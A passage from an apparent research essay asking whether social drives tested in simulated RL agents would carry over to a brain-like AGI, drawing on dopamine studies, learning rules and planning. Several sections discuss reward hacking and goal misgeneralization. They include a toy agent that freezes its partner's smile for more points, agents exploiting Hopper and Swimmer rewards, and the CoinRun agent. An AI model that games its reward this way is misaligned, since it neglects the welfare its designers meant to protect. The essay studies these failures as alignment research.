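Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the estimated value of the agent's previous situation, V(s′) is the estimated value of its new one, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose an agent values holding food at 1 point and standing beside its hungry partner with food at 3 points. When it walks over to the partner, it receives no reward, so with γ at 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of holding food rises from 1 to 1.17, although the partner hasn't eaten yet.

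The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, traces the idea that dopamine carries this kind of error to a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, which used recordings from monkeys learning to connect a flash of light with a reward. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) saw the expected pattern in mice that received water after a certain smell. At first, the dopamine signal rose strongly when the water came. Over five sessions, that response shrank and the response to the smell grew. Under the formula, expected water produces only a small error because V(s) already includes most of its value, while the smell produces an error because it is unexpected and raises the value of the situation.

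Dopamine neurons also differ from one another in a way that resembles some newer algorithms. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises the evidence that they vary in their reversal point, the reward size at which a neuron's signal switches from "worse than expected" to "better than expected". If a reward is equally likely to be 2 or 8 drops of juice, an "optimistic" neuron might have its reversal point at 7 and a "pessimistic" one at 3. Together they carry information about the whole range of likely rewards, whereas a basic TD learner stores only the average, 5. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar variety among single neurons in the primate cortex. This could matter for a social drive, because a learner that stores only averages cannot distinguish a plan that always gives its partner half a meal from one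 that gives a whole meal half the time and nothing otherwise.

### A rival account of dopamine

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a different explanation of the dopamine data. The Transmitter describes their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), as a causal learning model. TD learning estimates how much reward will follow a cue, whereas ANCCR looks back from each reward and estimates how often the cue came before it. The two estimates can differ a great deal. For example, if a partner always smiles after a meal but also smiles at many other times, a meal perfectly predicts a smile, but a smile is poor evidence of a recent meal.

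Qian and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish between the two accounts. Water followed smell A 75 per cent of the time. Two groups of mice then got the same extra water between these trials. One group got it without warning, and the other always smelled a new odour, C, first. In both groups, the extra water made smell A a less distinctive sign of reward, lowering its contingency by the usual measure from 0.75 to 0.25. But only the mice that got water without warning licked less after smell A. Their dopamine response to it also fell much more than the other group's.

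TD learning can explain the difference. Unannounced water raises the value of waiting, so odour A raises the mouse's expectations by less. If odour A raises them from 0 to 0.7, the prediction error is about 0.7, but if waiting is already worth 0.4, the error is only about 0.3. Odour C prevents most of this because the mouse learns to expect the extra water after C rather than at any moment.

However, not every TD model predicts this result. A model that stores no value for the time between trials predicts no change in either group, while a model with perfect timing predicts a fall in both. The successful model needed a suitable representation of the waiting period, and a neural network trained with TD errors developed a similar one. The behaviour therefore depended on how the learner divided up its experience as well as on the TD formula. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what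 the brain believes* (2025), nevertheless treats the results as support for TD learning against recent challenges.

*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, published in January 2026, defends ANCCR by arguing that mice may generalise between cues that lead to the same water. If they do, a mouse in the group with odour C still finds that some odour comes before every reward, and this protects what it has learned about odour A.

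Standard TD models have more trouble explaining how quickly animals learn. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), thirsty mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn the connection, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. The second group needed about a tenth as many trials, so total training time was about the same. The same pattern appeared with other intervals and with electric shocks.

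TD models usually let the modeller choose the learning rate, so they don't predict this rule. For a social drive, the rule could change which behaviours are learned first. Suppose a partner needs help 6 times an hour in one world and 50 times an hour in another. A learner that followed the mouse rule would take about the same time to learn to help in both. A textbook agent with a fixed learning rate would take roughly eight times as long in the first world, and in the meantime it might pick up some other habit that earns reward more often. But the two main groups of mice licked about equally once they had fully learned, so the rule may affect the course of learning more than the final behaviour.

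The most recent evidence favours TD learning again. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes work by Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, which also took part in the Qian study. When the researchers stimulated certain neurons in the striatum of mice, dopamine neurons fired a burst and then went quiet. The delayed quiet period in effect subtracts the recent past from the present, which is roughly what the formula requires. The circuit did this even in untrained mice. Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR and is a co-author of the Burke study, said the finding doesn't totally rule his model out, since ANCCR also depends on comparing the present with the recent past. Uchida said that TD error is only part of how the brain learns from reward.

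There is good evidence that something like a TD error exists in mammalian brains. This is probably the closest match between the simulated agents and a brain-like AGI, but it covers only the surprise signal and leaves open how billions of connections change in response.

### Two ways to assign credit

When a network makes an error, its learning rule has to determine which connections to change. This is the credit assignment problem, and deep learning solves it with backpropagation. The program compares the network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each connection would affect the error. It then adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

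*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposes that in the brain, neural activity changes before the connections do, the reverse of the order in backpropagation. In this scheme, called prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into the pattern of activity that would have given the correct answer. The connections then change to make that pattern more likely next time. Beren Millidge also wrote the essay on human values discussed earlier.

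They illustrate the difference with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, so it smells salmon but hears nothing. It ought to stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell. In a minimal version, the sight of the river activates one middle neuron, which activates one neuron for sound and one for smell. All three connections have a strength of 1, so the bear expects both at strength 1.

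Backpropagation finds an error only in the sound. With a learning rate of 0.2, it weakens the connection from the middle neuron to sound from 1 to 0.8, and the connection from sight to the middle neuron by the same amount. The smell also depends on the connection from sight to the middle neuron, so the bear now expects less salmon.

Under prospective configuration, the middle neuron first moves to the activity that best fits everything the bear has observed. An activity of 1 would match the sight of the river and the smell, and 0 would match the silence, so the neuron settles at the average, ⅔. At this activity, the predicted smell would be weaker than the observed one, so the rule strengthens the connection to smell and weakens the other two. The table uses a learning rate of 0.5 for prospective configuration so that both rules reduce the expected sound by about the same amount.

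| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one backpropagation update | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one prospective configuration update | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The unwanted loss of the smell is called interference. Song and colleagues measured it in randomly generated networks by comparing the direction the outputs moved with the direction they should have moved. Backpropagation did worse as networks became deeper, while prospective configuration stayed much closer to the right direction. Prospective configuration also learned faster in a 15-layer image-classification network.

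Prospective configuration's advantage over backpropagation was clearest in conditions that resemble an animal's life. Backpropagation usually averages over a batch of examples before changing the network's weights, and its performance dropped more when the researchers made both rules update after every example. When networks alternated between two sets of clothing pictures, prospective configuration forgot less of one set while learning the other. Its advantage was particularly large when the researchers kept changing which label went with which output. Its agents also collected more reward while training on three classic RL tasks.

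The two rules can also generalise differently. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course. The force went one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, people felt the "blue" force with a red background, and this changed how they moved the next time they saw blue. They had apparently inferred the blue context from the force alone. A small network trained with prospective configuration reproduced this, but the same network trained with backpropagation did not, because backpropagation doesn't change the weights on pathways that were inactive when the error occurred.

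Both effects could apply to a social drive. Suppose an agent finds that its partner has stopped enjoying berries. More interference may also make the agent less inclined to bring bread, while more inference about hidden causes may lead it to conclude that the partner is ill and change its behaviour in other ways. But Song and colleagues measured errors and rewards, and didn't test whether agents with the same reward settled on different kinds of behaviour. They also designed the comparison so that both rules reduce the same error, which gives some reason to expect similar results once learning is complete.

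It is also uncertain whether the brain uses prospective configuration. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, from April 2026, describes a model of the cortex that learns in a way close to backpropagation when its error signal is weak. A strong signal first moves the neurons' activity towards its target, as in Song's scheme. Song and colleagues also note that their networks behave like backpropagation if the connections change before the neurons have had time to settle. The two rules may therefore be ends of a range, and the brain could be anywhere along it.

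### Changing the algorithm but not the reward

The most thoroughly tested innate drive in deep RL is curiosity. Programmers add an exploration bonus to the score from a game:

reward = game score + β × bonus

One kind of bonus is 1/√N, where N is roughly how many times the agent has seen something like the current screen. A screen seen 4 times earns a bonus of 0.5, and one seen 100 times earns 0.1. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Marc Bellemare and colleagues added this bonus to DQN, an early deep RL algorithm, in Atari games where random exploration rarely finds any points. The agents made quick progress in several games, especially *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Venture*.

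*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tested this bonus and several newer ones with Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the bonuses still helped a lot, and three of them averaged close to 5,000 points. But in six other games classed as hard to explore, including *Venture*, Rainbow did about as well without any bonus, using only occasional random moves. In *Gravitar* it did clearly better without one. Over all 60 games, the bonuses improved some scores and lowered others by about as much. Retuning the settings did not change this conclusion, and training five times as long on the hard games did not help either.

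The 2016 and 2021 studies differ in more than the algorithm, so comparing them does not fully isolate the algorithm's effect. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the 2021 study, suggests a plausible reason for the different results. A better algorithm could learn more from the few rewards that random moves found, so the agent no longer needed the drive. Similarly, Hughes's team found that guilt and envy helped agents that were poor at connecting over-harvesting with its delayed harm.

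A newer study, *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), confirms part of the result. All the bonuses again performed similarly in *Montezuma's Revenge* and beat plain Rainbow. When the effects of the agent's actions were more random, a bonus based on counting did better than one based on prediction errors. The finding that curiosity helps when rewards are extremely rare has therefore held up, but more specific claims about where it helps and which version is best depend on the learner and the environment.

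Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made a more direct comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They gave four model-free algorithms the same rewards for moving simulated bodies. The table shows average scores over five runs.

| Body | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 1,255 | 3,043 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,965 | 2,715 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 3,072 | 2,926 |
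| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 214 | 107 |

DDPG was the best algorithm for HalfCheetah and the worst for the other three tasks. The algorithms also produced different behaviour. In Hopper, an agent earns a bonus for every step it survives, and the DDPG agent learned only to survive until time ran out. In Swimmer, an agent can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing without really swimming, and only TRPO averaged more than that. Each task's reward was the same for every algorithm, so the choice of algorithm helped determine whether an agent learned the intended behaviour or a substitute for it.

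Seemingly trivial differences also changed the scores. Three published implementations of TRPO scored about 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah with the same settings. PPO, the algorithm that Yoshida and Man used, scored 2,790 on Hopper with one common network shape and 61 with another. Henderson and colleagues then ran TRPO ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five, the same number of runs that Jaques's team had per setting. The difference between the two groups' learning curves was statistically significant.

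Scaling the reward had large effects too. In theory, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but DDPG failed to learn HalfCheetah when the researchers multiplied its rewards by less than 0.01. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that Atari researchers usually clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which makes a reward of 1,000 the same as a reward of 1. Under that convention, the envious agent's 10-point penalty in the inequity-aversion example would shrink to 1 while the guilty agent's 0.1-point penalty stayed the same, so the program would run a different drive from the one its designers specified.

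Castro also found that Rainbow's advantage over DQN can change greatly with the choice of games. He cites evidence that the ranking of algorithms depends on how long they train. By default, some popular software packages end an episode when the player loses a life and others do not, and this choice can greatly affect scores.

DQN and Rainbow are similar algorithms that both use TD errors and backpropagation. If a finding from these studies does not hold for both, it seems even less likely to hold for a brain, which probably differs more from each of them than they do from each other. This inference is reasonable for scores, rankings and success rates, but weaker when the disagreement comes from one algorithm failing to learn, because a capable brain-like learner might resemble the algorithm that succeeded. For example, DDPG did not learn to swim, but a stronger learner might well do so.

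Agreement between algorithms is useful but limited evidence, because nearly all of them depend on backpropagation and their results could be misleading in the same way. Yoshida and Man, Hughes's team and Jaques's team each used only one algorithm, so their experiments need repeating with others, preferably including one that assigns credit without backpropagation.

### Learners that never stop

A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after its training. Standard networks do this poorly. They can forget old tasks as they learn new ones, as they did with Song's clothing pictures, and after long training on changing data they can lose plasticity, becoming worse at learning anything new. Loss of plasticity could mislead researchers who study social drives. If a simulated agent stayed kind for a very long time, its drive might be producing stable kindness, or its network might have become too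 rigid to change. A brain-like AGI would presumably not become rigid in the same way.

In the toy world with the smiling partner, continual learning can change what an agent does even when the drive and the training are the same. An agent that never finds the hidden sequence in training will learn to bring food. If its connections are then fixed, it will keep bringing food even if it later performs the sequence by accident. If it is still learning, one accident can be enough to start raising the value it assigns to a frozen smile, which earns more reward than food does.

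Stopping the updates once an AGI has good motives may not be safer, because of the problem described earlier, which Byrnes calls "the visceral reaction updating dilemma" in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The signals that train the AGI may become misleading if the updates continue, and its old lessons may lose their meaning if they stop. Byrnes says he has repeatedly rejected a plan because of one side of the dilemma, switched to another, and then rejected that because of the other side.

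He now thinks both problems are unavoidable, since they would apply to humanity's future even if nobody built an AGI. He leans towards continued updates. He would also gain time by having the AGI advise people about the dangers of more powerful AI before anyone deploys radical new technology. He concedes this only delays the problem, because an AGI could change its basic concepts just by thinking hard about philosophy. He hopes it would use foresight to protect the values it considers important.

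Byrnes used to associate stopping the updates with a less ruthless AGI, but now thinks that by itself it produces things like phobias and risk aversion. Someone who has avoided dogs since being bitten, for instance, never has the pleasant encounters that would correct the fear. He leaves open whether pride in being honest needs occasional real approval to last, or whether developers could adjust some parameter to remove that need.

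Simulations could address a small part of this. Researchers could train agents until they help reliably, then change the simulated environment so that smiles no longer indicate well-being, and compare agents that keep learning with agents that do not.

### Homeostatic learning in animals

Researchers can check a reward function against a real brain by studying animals. Yoshida and Man's agents earn reward for moving their energy towards an ideal level, an idea from a theory of animal motivation. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as whatever fulfils a bodily need. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains that they treat each regulated quantity, such as water or energy, as one dimension of a space. The drive D is the distance between the animal's current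 state and its ideal state.

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water. If D is the ordinary straight-line distance from the animal's ideal state, it equals √(3² + 4²) = 5. Drinking 4 units of water reduces D to 3 and earns a reward of 2. Eating 3 units of food instead reduces D to 4 and earns a reward of 1. If the animal were already at its ideal level of water, drinking the same 4 units would increase D and earn a negative reward.

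Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that seeks this kind of reward is also keeping its body stable. The main idea fits in two lines. The reward at each step is the fall in D, so the discounted total is

[D(0) − D(1)] + γ[D(1) − D(2)] + γ²[D(2) − D(3)] + …

= D(0) − (1 − γ) × [D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …]

The animal cannot change its starting point, D(0), so it can increase its total reward only by reducing the sum in the last bracket, which adds up how far its body will be from the ideal state in future. This gives it a reason to act early if it expects a shortage, because it may do better to eat a little too much now than to go very hungry later.

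Animals behave broadly like this. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* notes that they look for nutrients before they urgently need them. Its main result is that the theory can account for dopamine responses that depend both on an animal's need for salt and on taste. These results are encouraging for a simple drive, because the same definition of reward describes an animal and works in a deep RL agent.

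They are a limited test of transfer, though. Researchers developed the theory with animal behaviour in mind and then fitted it to animal data, which is easier than predicting an animal's behaviour from a simulation. The theory defines the reward but not the learning rule, so even with a textbook rule it would not predict how quickly the mice in the Burke study learned. Hunger for salt also involves only the animal's own body, and a brain can sense its own salt level much more directly than whether a companion is happy.

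### Giving a mouse a known reward

To test whether the learning rule matters, researchers could start with Yoshida and Man's row world, where one agent carries food to another. They would change only the learning rule and keep the reward, the world and the network size the same. They could compare PPO, Rainbow, a network with prospective configuration and a learner that works backwards from rewards, as ANCCR does. Some copies of each agent would keep learning, and others would have their weights frozen. Researchers would first check that each algorithm can train an agent to keep its own energy at a healthy level, because otherwise a failure to help might only be a failure to learn.

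Detecting uncommon failures would require many runs. If 5 per cent of agents fail badly, five runs have a 77 per cent chance of including no such failures. With 100 runs, that chance is below 1 per cent.

The researchers could then try the same drive in mice. Normally nobody knows an animal's full reward function, but Uchida's team trained mice by using light to stimulate the endings of their dopamine neurons instead of giving them water. A similar method could reward a mouse whenever its partner eats. The mouse would have one lever that gives the partner food and another that triggers the light without feeding anyone, like the frozen smile in the toy world. A control group would get the same amount of stimulation at times unrelated to the partner. Both groups would keep their natural social drives, so the difference between them would show the effect of the artificial drive.

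The light might act directly as a prediction error. If so, its effect would not fade as the mouse came to expect it, and programmers would have to give the simulated agents the same kind of signal. Before testing the mice, the researchers would publish each algorithm's predictions, including which lever the mice will prefer and how quickly they will switch if they discover the useless lever second. If the predictions differed, the mice's behavior could show which was closest. If the predictions agreed and the mice behaved as predicted, that would be evidence that the result holds under a brain's learning rules as well as artificial ones. A mismatch would be harder to interpret because it could have other causes, since mice also have far larger networks than the agents and may plan ahead.

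## Whether world models and planning change what a drive produces

Most of the agents in the social-drive experiments were model-free. A brain-like AGI could consider plans it has never carried out, including plans that satisfy a drive in ways its designer never imagined.

### The smiling partner with and without a planner

In the toy world with the smiling partner, the agent earns 5 points for each 10-step food delivery, or 1 point per step once it has frozen the partner's face with the hidden 12-action sequence. Suppose the agent has five possible actions, one fewer than in the earlier calculation, which makes the sequence easier to find. A random string of 12 actions matches it with probability

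1 / 5¹² = 1 / 244,140,625

A researcher trains ten agents from different seeds for 100,000 episodes each, and each agent makes one random try per episode. That is a million tries, so the chance that any of the ten finds the sequence is about 0.4 per cent. The true chance is lower, because an agent acts less randomly once it has learned to bring food. The researcher will almost certainly see ten kind agents, each earning 50 points per episode.

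Suppose an agent has a world model that includes the freezing mechanism, and it scores its plans with the reward function itself. It can compare the 50 points from food with the 88 from the sequence without trying either, so it freezes the partner's face in its first episode.

That result assumes the planner looks far enough ahead. A planner that looks only 10 steps ahead will keep bringing food, because food earns 5 points in that time and the sequence earns nothing. With the same drive and knowledge, a planner that looks 30 steps ahead will choose the sequence, which earns 18 points by then, compared with 15 for food.

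Many planning agents score their plans with a learned value function instead. In training, the partner smiled exactly when the agent had fed it. Suppose the value function has the form

value = a × (partner is smiling) + b × (partner is fed)

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If a fed, smiling partner turned out to be worth 5 points, training has established only that a + b = 5. The value of a hungry partner with a frozen smile is a, which training never tested. If a is 5 and b is 0, the planner rates the frozen smile as highly as a fed partner, and prefers it because it never fades. If a is 0 and b is 5, the planner sees nothing good in a frozen face. It keeps bringing food even though it knows how to make the partner smile all day.

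| Agent | What it does | Points per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Acts from habit, has never performed the sequence | Brings food | 50 |
| Plans 10 steps ahead, scores plans by the reward function | Brings food | 50 |
| Plans 30 steps ahead, scores plans by the reward function | Freezes the face | 88 |
| Scores plans by a value function that values smiles | Freezes the face | 88 |
| Scores plans by a value function that values a fed partner | Brings food | 50 |

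### Whether agents pursue reward

The last agent in the table illustrates a claim by Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher with a doctorate in RL theory. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that trained agents will not usually care about reward for its own sake. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and so gradually shapes the agent.

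In his main example, a person presses a reward button each time an AI puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's network is processing rubbish and bins when it earns the reward, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and throw it away. By the time the AI learns how the button works and considers pressing it, it judges plans by how much rubbish ends up in bins. Pressing the button would train it to press the button instead of throwing away rubbish, so it leaves the button alone.

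Turner answers two common arguments for the opposite view. The first is that some RL algorithms provably end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. He replies that the proofs require far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If the proofs applied to people, everyone would travel across the world to take the most rewarding drugs. The ten kind agents in the toy world fit his reply, because they never tried the option with the higher reward. The second argument is that training selects agents that earn high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the world, training favours agents that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people want other things.

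In 2023 Turner added a note to the essay saying that it is about model-free policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes PPO. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that this excludes the systems that matter most, those that plan. Gwern's example was the chess program AlphaZero, which explores a tree of possible moves and replies and uses a network to estimate the value of the positions where the search stops. As the search gets deeper, more branches reach the end of the game, and the real result replaces the network's estimate. With enough search, errors in the estimates disappear and only the reward matters. Gwern therefore sees the network as just a cache, a store of approximate answers that saves time. Gwern also noted that, when ahead, programs of this kind will give up pieces or territory to make the win more certain, because their reward depends on winning and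 not on the margin.

Turner replied that a system can learn its value function from reward, and use it to search, without aiming at reward. It may be aiming at something that correlated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. He would accept Gwern's description if most of the system's power came from searching directly on the reward signal. Gwern answered that the value estimates come from reward and that the system eventually corrects errors in them.

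Gwern and Turner each describe a planner that could exist. One that looks 30 steps ahead and evaluates outcomes with the reward function would behave as Gwern expects, while one that values only a fed partner would behave as Turner expects. AlphaZero has an exact model of the rules, and its games end quickly and often, but a planner in the real world can rarely search to the end of anything. Even one 100-step episode of the toy world allows 5¹⁰⁰ (about 8 × 10⁶⁹) sequences of actions. A brain-like AGI would therefore have to rely heavily on learned values, which supports Turner's view. But Gwern's view gains support if the AGI tries the frozen smile even once and keeps learning, because the reward would then start to change those values.

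Even if Turner is right, the partner may not be safe. An agent in the toy world could care about the partner's welfare, the partner's smile or the reward number itself, and Turner's argument is only about the last. He has since explained that he never meant to deny specification gaming, and an agent that freezes faces because it values smiles fits his theory well. He also now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have the concept of reward when their RL training begins. A brain-like AGI that learned from scratch would be more like a child, who comes to value friends and favourite foods long before learning about dopamine.

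Byrnes accepts that RL and planning don't produce perfect maximisers, but he doesn't think being imperfect makes an agent kind. A callous agent can make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences or want something other than its reward. People would be no safer with an AGI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies than with one that wanted only paperclips, because neither would have any concern for people. He adds that much of the writing by Turner's camp is about model-free agents, which differ from the AGI he expects, so the two sides often talk past each other.

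Byrnes's point in the toy example is about b, the weight on the partner's actual welfare. If b is zero, it hardly matters to the partner whether the agent wants smiles or reward.

### Coins, walls and keys

Researchers can find out what an agent has learned to value by training it where two goals coincide, then testing it where they differ. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and usually went past the coin. It missed fewer coins than it would have if they had been invisible, so it did not ignore them completely.

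The team then examined the actor and the critic separately. The critic gave its highest values to views of the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference. When the team made the end wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

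A planner that chose its actions using this critic would have stopped at the wall. It would behave differently from the original agent despite having the same reward, world and training, and neither would be pursuing the coin. Yoshida and Man's agents also have an actor and a critic, so before anyone adds a planner to them, it would be worth checking whether the critic values the partner's energy or something that usually accompanies it, such as the act of passing food.

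Agents can also come to value a means as if it were an end. In another of Langosco's games, agents used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that people make a similar mistake when they write reward functions, often mixing what they want with what they think will bring it about. A designer makes this mistake by rewarding an agent for handing over food when the aim is the partner's welfare.

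Later work suggests misgeneralization is fairly easy to reduce in small games. Langosco's team found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports better results in grid worlds from training methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, found that an agent that kept learning in the new levels went for the coin without receiving any information about reward there.

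More varied training, the usual remedy when an agent learns the wrong goal, would backfire in the toy world. It works in CoinRun because the reward function there is right, but the toy world's reward function mistakenly rewards the partner's smiles. An agent that values a fed partner is kind because it has learned a different goal from the one its reward function specifies. If the designer added episodes in which hungry partners smile out of politeness, the agent would earn points for those smiles too, and would learn more accurately that only smiles count.

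It would therefore help to know in advance which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 model-free agents to find objects in mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, and most then learned to reach a second. The researchers then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, most of which it had never pursued. The choices were consistent enough that Brown and Young could score each object using three-quarters of the pairs and predict the more popular object in about 90 per cent of the rest.

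Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, but in one of Langosco's mazes, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Agents seem to follow the more noticeable feature, but which feature is more noticeable depends on the network and the images. The toy value function shows how this can happen. If the smile and the feeding produce equally strong signals in the network, and both weights start at zero, standard gradient learning gives each 2.5 of the 5 points. If the smile's signal is twice as strong, the smile gets 4 points and the feeding gets 1.

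Brown and Young also found that agents often kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second one. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young used these patterns to build a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. If brain-like learners behave similarly, an AGI's early experiences with people could strongly influence its later values, and experiments on small agents might reveal the general pattern. But the model predicts the preferences of habit-based agents in mazes, and the CoinRun result shows that an agent's habits can differ from the values a planner would use.

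Planning may also protect against some misgeneralization. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose a target and then estimate whether they can reach it, which lets them reject some targets that result from misgeneralization. This check would not stop an agent from freezing a face, because the agent can reach that target.

### Planning inside model-free networks

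The agents in the social-drive experiments may plan more than the term "model-free" implies. The term means that the programmer didn't build in a world model for planning, but a network can still learn to plan during training. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network was trained for 250 million steps. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and it does three rounds of computation before each move.

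The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's memory to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move. In some puzzles, the agent first formed an obvious but impossible route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

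Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these plans by editing them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's memory to mark the short route as unused and the long route as the one to take. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts. In levels where a box had two routes, the agent pushed it along the long one in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8 per cent of attempts for walking and 4.1 per cent for pushing.

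The network seems to search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, whereas the usual planning algorithms in RL simulate one future step after another. A planner that worked this way would find the hidden sequence in the toy world much more easily. A forward search might have to cover all 244 million strings of 12 actions. A search that went six steps forwards from the present and six backwards from the frozen smile would have to cover only about 2 × 5⁶, or 31,250, strings of six actions. But the planner's world model would need to include the fact that a face can freeze, and what leads up to it.

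A second example is closer to the social-drive agents. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used PPO to train agents with a memory layer, the same general design as Yoshida and Man's. The agents had to find food and water on a 96-by-96 grid while avoiding predators. Food grew in scattered patches that ran out and slowly recovered, and after each death the agent started again in a new world. The agents first explored in loops around their starting point, then moved more directly between the patches they remembered. They preferred patches they had visited recently and found rich in food.

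Simmons-Edler and colleagues could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its memory layer, and they interpret this as a sign of planning. This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban edits, because the future positions of an agent that follows a fixed route out of habit are also predictable. The researchers also gave their agents extra training in tracking their position, which Yoshida and Man's agents did not have.

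*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its world, and that one could extract this model from its behaviour. This is a theoretical reason to expect an AGI to have a world model. The proof does not cover an agent that has only ever pursued one goal, so we can't use it to tell whether a small agent that feeds its partner is planning or acting out of habit.

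These findings narrow the gap between simulated agents and a brain-like AGI, because an agent labeled "model-free" may still be able to plan. But Bush's team points out that nobody knows whether ordinary networks learn to plan in ordinary worlds. Training by reward is also unlikely to teach a network about things that have never affected its reward. The Sokoban agent learned to plan with boxes because it had to move them. A similar agent in the toy world might learn to plan its food deliveries very well and still learn nothing about freezing faces.

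### How far an agent looks ahead

Planning also affects which reward function works best. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) studies a simulated bird that lives in three dead-end corridors on a 3-by-3 grid. One worm is always at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The bird can see the worm, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and it sometimes needs to plan eight steps ahead to foresee eating. If it can't plan that far, every action seems equally good and it moves at random.

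The researchers wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the obvious reward was 1 point per worm. They compared this with

reward = v × (bird has just eaten) + w × (1 − 1/c)

where v and w are weights and c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing from the second term, while repeating it after 10 steps earns 0.9w. The bird therefore explores systematically until a worm comes within range of its planning. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the weights that led the bird to eat the most worms.

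At intermediate planning depths, the extra term helped a lot. Some birds that had it ate at least as many worms as birds that planned two steps further without it. At a depth of eight or more, the extra term could not improve on simply rewarding the bird for eating. The researchers suggest that, in general, a reward that differs from the designer's goal helps agents with limited abilities, and that the benefit disappears as those limits disappear.

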